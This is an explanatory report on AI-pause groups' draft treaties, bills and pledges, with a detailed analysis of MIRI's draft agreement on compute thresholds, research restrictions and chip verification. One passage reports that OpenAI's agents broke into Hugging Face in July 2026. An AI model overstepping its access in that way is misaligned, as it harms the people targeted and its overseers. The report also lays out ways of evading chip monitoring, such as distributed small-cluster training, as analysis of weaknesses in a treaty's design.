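# Draft treaties, model bills and parliamentary pledges written by AI pause and safety groups

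## Who writes these texts, and how a draft becomes law

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. A number of campaign groups want governments to ban it, and some have drafted treaties between states, bills for national parliaments, amendments to bills already under debate, and short statements for legislators to sign. The main drafters are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and PauseAI, and their main audiences are the UK Parliament and the US Congress.

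MIRI drafted a treaty that no government has requested partly because members of both houses of Congress wanted to know which specific legislative proposals would help, according to its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. ControlAI argues similarly in its funding appeal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, that a concrete text gives people something to discuss, attack and refine, and shows a doubtful policymaker that a ban can at least be put into words. Neither group regards its drafts as final.

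Timing explains the rest. Legislatures neglect most problems for years and then turn to one of them suddenly, often after a disaster or an election. The political scientist John Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Careful drafting tends to take longer than the window stays open, so whoever already has a text has an advantage. Congress, for example, had argued over a comprehensive oil-spill liability law since the mid-1970s without passing one when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act, which drew on those years of stalled bills, became law in August 1990.

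A campaign group's own text can also succeed without a disaster. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005 to win a binding UK climate law, for which it had a draft bill. lgonza (2026) recounts in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and the government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch. The Climate Change Act followed in November 2008. But Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff, and most of the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

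Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, applied the policy-window argument to AI shortly after the US elections of November 2026. He guesses that Congress will not override a president opposed to AI regulation without another event at least as shocking as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. After such an event, he argues, willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater, so some people should write excellent legislation now. He also expects that the typical legislator in that debate will know much less about AI than today's specialists do, and that an angry public may want to obstruct AI companies for the sake of it. The quality of a prepared draft therefore matters more, because a legislature in a hurry is more likely to adopt it and less likely to notice its faults.

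In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act before another warning shot.

### The three main drafters

MIRI is an American nonprofit that spent roughly 2000 to 2022 on technical research into building smarter-than-human AI safely. It now warns that nobody knows how to do this, and studies how governments could stop anyone from trying. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and about $8 million in 2026. Its year-end fundraiser raised $3.4 million of a $6 million goal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves. MIRI's governance team wrote the draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis and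 colleagues published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

ControlAI, founded in October 2023 and based in London, wants an international prohibition on superintelligence and pursues it mainly by meeting legislators one at a time. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) reports fewer than 15 staff and 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a nonprofit company in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US, which leaves it free to lobby there. On its funding, *Wired* reported that ControlAI has the support of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, as quoted in Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026), an article hostile to the group. ControlAI has appealed for $50 million a year, which it estimates would give it about a 10% chance of securing a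 ban. One reader commented on the appeal that this was an enormous overestimate and asked what forecasting record supported it.

PauseAI is the smallest of the three and the closest to a protest movement. It began as a group of volunteers and, according to its donations page, became a registered foundation in February 2024. It raises money from donations, grants and merchandise sales, and gives small grants and stipends to volunteers. Its roadmap includes letter-writing workshops to press national politicians to open treaty negotiations. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said the British chapter costs around £100,000 a year and warned that the international organisation could pay for it only until the end of June 2026.

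### What a signature commits someone to

The groups write four kinds of text, and each commits a politician who signs it to something quite different.

| Text | Who puts a name to it | What the name commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement: a proposed treaty from a private group | Nobody with legal effect, until states negotiate something like it | Nothing at first. A state that ratifies the finished treaty must obey it under international law |
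| Model bill: a complete draft statute | The legislator who introduces it, and any co-sponsors | Public support for a whole law, penalties included. Once enacted, it binds everyone in its jurisdiction |
| Amendment: a change to a bill already in the legislature | The legislators who propose it | Support for one provision, which becomes law only if the legislature accepts it and passes the bill |
| Pledge: a public statement | Any legislator | A position on the record. It binds nobody in law and creates no duty to vote for a later bill |

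Counts of names are therefore not comparable across the rows. lgonza counted 125 UK signatories to ControlAI's pledge as of 5 May 2026, while 11 MPs co-sponsored the shutdown amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. A pledge also gives the campaign that runs it a countable result, which ControlAI wanted from its meetings with lawmakers.

Authorship can also be unclear, because a model bill can change on its way to a sponsor. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that ControlAI drew up the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. ControlAI's role in the US was less direct. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The blogger Sayer Ji (2026) first claimed in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted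 in London* that the London group had written the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Ji then published a correction saying that, according to *TIME*, ControlAI wrote the UK bill and consulted on the US one.

### From draft to law

A draft agreement must go through the most steps to become law. Governments must first decide to negotiate, and their diplomats will rewrite whatever text they start from. Once they agree on the wording, each government signs the treaty and then binds its state by ratifying it. The treaty usually takes effect only after a set number of ratifications. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. In the United Kingdom, the government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can vote to delay it. Parliament must also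 pass a separate act if the treaty requires changes to domestic law. In both countries the executive negotiates treaties, so the legislature can press a president or prime minister to seek one but cannot conclude it itself.

British campaigners can get a bill introduced more easily, but getting it passed is hard. Any MP who is not a minister may introduce a private member's bill. To become law, the bill needs a second reading (the first debate, and possible vote, on its general principle), detailed examination in committee, further votes in the Commons, the same stages in the House of Lords, and royal assent. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves these bills 13 Fridays in a session. Opponents can keep talking until time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate. If a bill's turn comes after the day's business ends, a single MP can stop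 it by calling out "object". Bills that are unfinished when the session ends lapse.

This is why Pinsent Masons calls it very rare for such a bill to become law, citing a lack of parliamentary time and government support. A sympathetic government can supply the time, as it did for the Abortion Act 1967, which began as a private member's bill. The Sobel bill does not have that help so far. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government called it the wrong approach. A private member's bill can still serve as a public argument that ministers later take up in a bill of their own, as happened with the climate law.

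In the US Congress, a bill goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote, and most bills get no further. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House of Representatives. In practice the Senate needs 60 votes out of 100, because ending debate on most legislation takes that many. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A bill that has not passed when a Congress ends must start again in the next one, and the Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027.

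Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach for an AI bill, partly because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already favour action. He doubts that, at present levels of concern, Congress has the votes to override a veto unless the sponsors weaken the rules until they do little. By his count of the election results, the Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If those figures hold, a united Democratic party would need 4 Republican senators to end debate, but 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Sponsors could get round this problem by adding a short amendment to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the annual defence bill, instead of proposing a free-standing ban. Presidents find these annual bills hard to veto.

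### Training computation as a legal yardstick

Several of the drafts define which AI systems a ban covers by the amount of computation used to train them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running the model on huge quantities of data. The computation is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

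For today's language models, a common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, ten thousand chips would finish the job in about 18 days.

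A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk. The model in the example falls below that threshold, but with twice the training text it would reach 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Lawyers and inspectors can work with a threshold set in training operations, because a developer knows the number before the run begins and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the days they ran. But the danger comes from what a system can do, and as training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable systems each year. A text can instead define the forbidden system by its abilities, which are more closely tied to the danger but much harder to establish before anyone has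 built it.

### Readiness, specificity and political reach

Three tests help to judge texts as different as a treaty and a two-paragraph pledge.

A text is ready if a legislature or a group of states could adopt it as written. A ready bill names the body that will enforce it, gives that body its powers, and sets penalties and a start date. The drafters rate their own work poorly on this measure. MIRI says that its authors are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes, and in December 2025 it wrote that it was only beginning to move from broad questions to packages it could hand directly to politicians. These shortcomings matter much more in a text meant for use in a crisis than in a discussion paper, because somebody else will have only a few weeks to settle whatever the drafters left open.

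A text is specific if readers can tell what it forbids. One practical test is whether a company's lawyer, reading it the day before a training run, could say if the run is legal. A compute threshold lets the lawyer answer, though the answer is not always sensible. The UK bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, so the lawyer would have to predict what a system that does not yet exist will be able to do. More specific texts probably attract fewer signatures, since each precise clause gives some potential supporter a reason to decline.

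A text's political reach depends on how much power its backers have, rather than how many there are. A minister can find parliamentary time and a committee chair can schedule a vote, while a backbencher can mostly speak and sign. In an article that declares close ties to ControlAI, lgonza went through UK government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbench MPs and peers.

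## What MIRI's draft agreement would forbid

MIRI's governance team published its draft agreement on 18 November 2025. The central rule would limit the size of AI training runs worldwide, supported by restrictions on research and a system for tracking AI chips. These measures would stay in force until AI development could proceed safely, which the team thinks may take decades.

Much of the draft agreement's wording comes from an annotated draft "Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence", which MIRI put online alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction.

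The November agreement is later and fuller than the book's treaty. Scher and colleagues kept the treaty's three training limits and added replies to objections, a staged path to adoption and methods for finding existing chips. The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 states, which would take most decisions by simple majority. The November agreement gives control to the United States and China instead. Its notes on Article VII still mention the agency, although the agreement no longer creates it. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same limits but omits the appendices, which contain the articles, so a legislator who wants clauses to work from needs the November version.

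### Two governments in charge

The states that join form a coalition. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit more. Any decision the council takes on its own initiative must be unanimous. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years. Any council member can veto the body's decisions. Other states may send representatives to the body's research division, and the council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote on the limits that bind them.

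Scher and colleagues chose this structure because the United States and China lead AI development and because a small council can change the rules quickly. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. They expect the two governments to get nearly every other country to join, partly because only members could own the chips that need supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

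The notes to the book's treaty already pointed out that a strong international agency requires governments to trust it, while a bilateral deal requires each side to give up less autonomy. But a council of two rivals that must agree on everything is easy to block. Washington or Beijing could hold up changes to the AI rules over an unrelated dispute, such as one about trade or Taiwan.

The drafters do not expect governments to adopt the whole text at once. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the two countries might begin by jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

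### What happens at each size of training run

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as any AI so far above human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could establish that about a system still in training, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and in practice those limits determine what is legal.

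| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free: no report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal only with a report in advance and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the Technical Body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle band, the developer's government must give the Technical Body all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both countries must be at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. A French university with a modest language model, for example, would need American and Chinese officials on site before it could start. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained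 model and can order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. The book's treaty was less strict than this November text, because it let the developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days and did not ask for more time.

Chips can perform arithmetic at different levels of precision, and less precise operations run faster. Article II also requires developers to count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so that they can't halve the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

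The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training deals with models that already exist. Post-training is the further training developers usually do after a model's main run, for example to make it follow instructions or reason through problems. Scher and colleagues write that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, and no government could recall them, so the draft would let people keep using them and modify them up to the limit. A limit of 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion more tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

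The notes explain this clause as a rule for old models, but Article IV applies it to every post-training run, including those on small new models. Neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. If a developer split a large job into runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, inspectors could notice because each run would still need approval, but they would not be told about runs below 10²² FLOP.

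### GPT-4 and a small open model

A common estimate is that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, though it has never published the figure. That is 20 times the prohibition threshold and 2,000 times the monitoring threshold. Under the draft agreement, OpenAI could keep offering GPT-4, but nobody could train another model with that much computation without an exception. MIRI notes that GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models estimated to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

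For a small open model, take the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta also released in 2023. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

This falls in the middle band, at about 8 times the monitoring threshold and a twelfth of the prohibition threshold. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released a year later, used about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would still be legal with approval but is close to the prohibition threshold. The agreement would forbid training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), two larger open models that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier.

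The agreement would cover systems much smaller than the few giant ones people usually associate with superintelligence, though it would still not affect hobbyists. MIRI calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP if they ran at their theoretical peak. At the more realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, they would take about 18 days.

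Developers of specialised systems could also ask for exceptions. The Technical Body could authorise runs, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its Director-General considers safe. Either council member could veto such an exception.

### How the limits could change or end

The Technical Body can propose new thresholds, which either country can veto. It would have some evidence for its proposals, because inspectors would see what developers achieve in the middle band and Article XIII lets the body test new models. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

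This emergency power looks weaker than it did in the book's treaty, where a majority of the 15-member council could keep a change in force. Now the United States and China must both agree to keep it. If the Director-General lowered the cap after learning of a much more efficient training method, and one of the two countries had companies that would profit from that method, its government could let the change lapse after a month by withholding its agreement. The clause's wording would also let the Director-General raise a threshold if keeping it low posed the security risk.

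The limits have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift them once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. States would also want broad agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

MIRI accepts that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argues for planning a longer one because leaders can always end it early. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. MIRI replies that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to help, and that building more capable ones brings back the original danger.

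### Why the authors count operations

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what AI systems can do, but a developer learns a new model's abilities only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. The paper adds that the amount of computation used in training tracks ability reasonably well.

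In the same post, MIRI acknowledges that little supports the particular figure of 10²⁴. Researchers can use small training runs to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but it is much harder to infer the model's real-world abilities from that forecast. The method also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same, which they do not. MIRI therefore describes the thresholds as a gamble. States would be betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins, and that illicit research afterwards will not make 10²² FLOP enough.

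MIRI still argues for a low threshold, by analogy with a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake hard. The analogy works for readers who already believe disaster lies ahead. Someone who thinks superintelligence is many decades away will mostly see the lost benefits, and MIRI agrees that a threshold set too low would waste a huge amount of value. The underlying disagreement is about how likely disaster is, which choosing a threshold cannot settle.

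A limit on training also misses some of the ways AI systems improve. A model can often do better if it uses more computation while answering, which specialists call inference scaling. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training computation. *The Inference Gap* points out that a developer could stay under a threshold during training and make up the difference at inference. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI's own fellowship programme, examined what the trend means for the agreement's limits. Scher and colleagues had already conceded the point in part. They thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate if they waited.

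### A fixed cap gets looser every year

Better algorithms and data allow developers to build more capable models under a fixed threshold. The pace of these improvements matters a great deal because MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after publication.

Scher and colleagues use a figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes gains from post-training, and estimates a yearly factor between 16 and 60. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, puts the yearly factor at several, possibly ten or more. Epoch AI also warns that the estimates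 depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change a result by nearly a factor of ten.

The next table shows how large a run would have been needed in the starting year to match a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP in later years, if each rate held steady.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
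| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap that begins in late 2027 would still hold new models well below that frontier at the slowest rate, but at the fastest it would permit models beyond any that existed when the number was chosen.

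The fastest rate is probably too high for this purpose. It measures how little computation developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached, and recent models may do well on tests partly because their developers trained them with those tests in mind. Some also use more computation when answering, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. Even so, a factor of 10 would use up most of the safety margin in two years. The July 2026 conference version still uses the factor of 3, seven months after MIRI published the higher estimate.

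Before the agreement takes effect, MIRI's only protection is to set the threshold low and let negotiators revise it. MIRI says it is not tied to its thresholds and expects much more deliberation over them, so 10²⁴ would be a poor number to copy into a bill years later without recalculating it.

MIRI's stronger safeguard, once the agreement is in force, is a ban on research that makes training more efficient. The list of approved techniques serves the same purpose, because developers in the middle band could not use methods invented after the agreement began. Without these restrictions, a compute cap would slowly become unenforceable. If training became three times more efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about five H100 chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, instead of 16. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI considers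 morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

A sudden advance, unlike steady progress, might come without warning. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7 on its own, according to Ho and colleagues. A similar discovery could make the cap ineffective before the Technical Body knew about it.

### The research restrictions

Article VIII covers research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. It lists four kinds:

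- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or to evade the training thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body's research division would sort this work into Controlled Research, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and Banned Research, which nobody could conduct. The division could change both definitions, subject to the council's veto, and might later add other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. The November text omits Article VIII from the list of articles to which the Technical Body may propose ordinary changes, although Article VIII relies on that procedure. The book's treaty included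 Article VIII in that list.

Much ordinary AI work would stay legal. Article VIII encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and specialised robots, provided it does not advance general abilities. Data centres could keep running existing AI services under supervision. The drafters hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop.

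That hope is hard to reconcile with the two clauses on chips. The factories that make the most advanced AI chips use much of the same technology to make processors for phones and laptops, so a freeze on manufacturing improvements would affect most of the computer industry. The draft includes hardware because more efficient chips need less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. That argument is reasonable, but including hardware makes the ban much wider than the phrase "AI research" suggests.

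The software clause is also vague. A company can check a training run against the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold, but the clause gives no numbers for "significantly" and "dramatically", and Article VIII does not settle which of the four kinds of research are banned and which are only controlled. Researchers would have to ask the division, and while they waited, cautious universities would probably stop more work than the agreement requires. Article VIII also has no express exemption for alignment research. Most alignment research would not be restricted, but a new training method can make a model both more obedient and more capable. Since the agreement is partly meant to give this field time, it should settle whether such work is allowed.

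### Publication, teaching and free speech

Members must not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned Research, and the forbidden kinds of help include teaching and publishing. The wording binds only governments, but according to the notes, each government would also have to prevent these activities within its borders. A professor who lectured on a banned technique or a student who posted a paper about one could therefore face penalties.

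In the United States, a ban on publishing research would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects scientific publication along with other speech. US courts are especially reluctant to allow orders that forbid publication in advance. Ratifying the agreement would not solve this, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They argue that nothing else would work, because AI improves through both larger training runs and better algorithms, and a limit on only one leaves the other open. They also point to precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose their own work. In 1975, biologists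 meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to carry out some dangerous experiments with DNA.

These precedents give limited support. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional. The Court might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. The paper also cites the export rules that restricted cryptography until 1996, without mentioning that a federal court ruled that year that computer code is speech and that the licensing scheme for encryption software was unconstitutional. Asilomar was voluntary, so it is a precedent for scientists agreeing to hold back, not for compelling them to.

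Nuclear weapons research was also easier to keep secret, because governments ran most of the early work themselves, whereas knowledge of AI is already spread across companies, universities and public websites. The authors recognise this difficulty and suggest that governments begin by restricting the publication and funding of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A court would therefore have to consider the speech problem almost immediately.

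In response to the worry that the agreement's powers would help authoritarian governments, MIRI argues that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. It proposes narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency to prevent abuse. Article VIII contains no procedure for a researcher to appeal to an independent court, though an American legislator adapting the text would almost certainly need to add one.

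## How MIRI's draft agreement would be checked and enforced

The limits on training and research would do little unless the United States and China could each check that the other was complying. Scher and colleagues build most of the checks around chips. Software is easy to copy and move across borders, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories.

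### Finding and moving the chips

Article V requires each government to find every "covered chip cluster" in its territory, defined as a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, so the rule would cover some university laboratories.

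Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to bring all these clusters into facilities they have declared to the Coalition Technical Body. They would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring, while a company with a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Nobody could move AI chips without 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report chips as broken and repair them later.

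The draft agreement uses two arms control treaties as models for verification. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and inspected each other's sites. Unlike those ships and missiles, which governments owned, most AI chips belong to private companies, so an American government that wanted to relocate them might have to use eminent domain and pay compensation.

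The 120-day deadline also conflicts with the draft's appendix on locating chips, which allows up to two years for the smallest covered clusters. The next table shows the appendix's schedule alongside the time a cluster of each size would need to reach the training thresholds.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Just under 3 hours | Day 1 |
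| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Just under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Large clusters of AI chips are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a site with 50,000 uses as much as a sizeable town. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, because a smelter's power supply could disguise a data centre. For smaller clusters, the authorities would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, and offers to buy or store people's chips.

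In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) said it was unclear whether governments could find the smaller data centres. He also worried that the United States and China might each put some chips aside before the count began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 10,000 would be enough to reach the prohibition threshold in 28 hours. They reply that a secret project also needs builders, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might leave a trace or talk. This is plausible for a project with 10,000 chips, but much less so for one with 100.

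### A cluster just under the limit

A laboratory with exactly 16 H100s would not have to declare them. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. MIRI assumes 50% utilisation, which means that the chips achieve half of their peak speed:

16 × 0.5 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2 years

MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At the more typical 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the run would take about five years. Few people would wait that long to train a model in secret, especially if others might find a faster method in the meantime.

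The 16-chip limit works less well for existing models. Sixteen chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP cap on further training in about 73 days, so someone could take a powerful open model past the cap on unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues calculated times for the other two thresholds but not this one.

A cheat could also spread the work over many small clusters. Fifty sets of 16 chips would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if exchanging data took no time. In practice the work would take much longer, because ordinary internet connections are slower than those inside a data centre. The scheme would be illegal, because the definition of a covered cluster includes chips that work together from separate buildings, but no single site would look suspicious. MIRI returned to this problem in an April 2026 post on catching illicit distributed training.

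The Technical Body could respond by lowering the limit. In August 2025, Scher described a limit of eight H100s, and his team doubled it before publishing the agreement in November. A lower limit would slow cheaters, but governments would have to find many more small clusters, which are already hard to detect.

### Telling what a chip is doing

Companies could keep running existing AI models under the agreement, so inspectors would need to distinguish that work, called inference, from training. One method relies on the fact that training a large model requires far more communication between chips than inference does. During training, groups of chips process different data and repeatedly send each other updates to the model. If inspectors replaced the fast connections between groups of, say, 64 chips with slow ones, the chips could still answer users' questions but could hardly train a large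 model together.

Inspectors could also make operators record their computations, then rerun a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. Article VII adds cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power and heat. Ideally the chips would report what they were doing, but the government being inspected would hold them and could tamper with them. According to Scher, today's chips are not secure enough to prevent that.

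Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher said the research was at an early stage, and that it was still unsettled how large each group of chips should be, how slow the connections should be, and whether better methods of distributed training would make the approach unworkable. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that chips able to resist tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and less secure versions only months. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate, but had seen little progress by the time they published. MIRI has since supported research projects on slow connections and on secure areas inside chips, and surveyed the hidden routes by which data could leave a data centre, but an inspector could not yet install the results.

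Under Article VII, if inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off. In principle, the agreement could therefore start before verification methods are ready. But if those methods turned out to be inadequate, governments would have to shut down permitted AI services that millions of people use, and would be under enormous pressure to accept weaker proof instead.

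Inference would become a problem in itself if AI systems could do AI research. A company could then advance the field by using an existing model to find better training methods, so inspectors would have to examine prompts and outputs. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that no existing model was clearly capable of this. Anyone adapting the draft now needs to reassess that, because a check that only separates training from inference is not enough if models can do AI research.

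Military and intelligence sites are another weak spot. Article VII gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and relies more on automated monitoring there. MIRI included this to make the agreement acceptable to armed forces, but a government with a secret project would probably put it at such a site.

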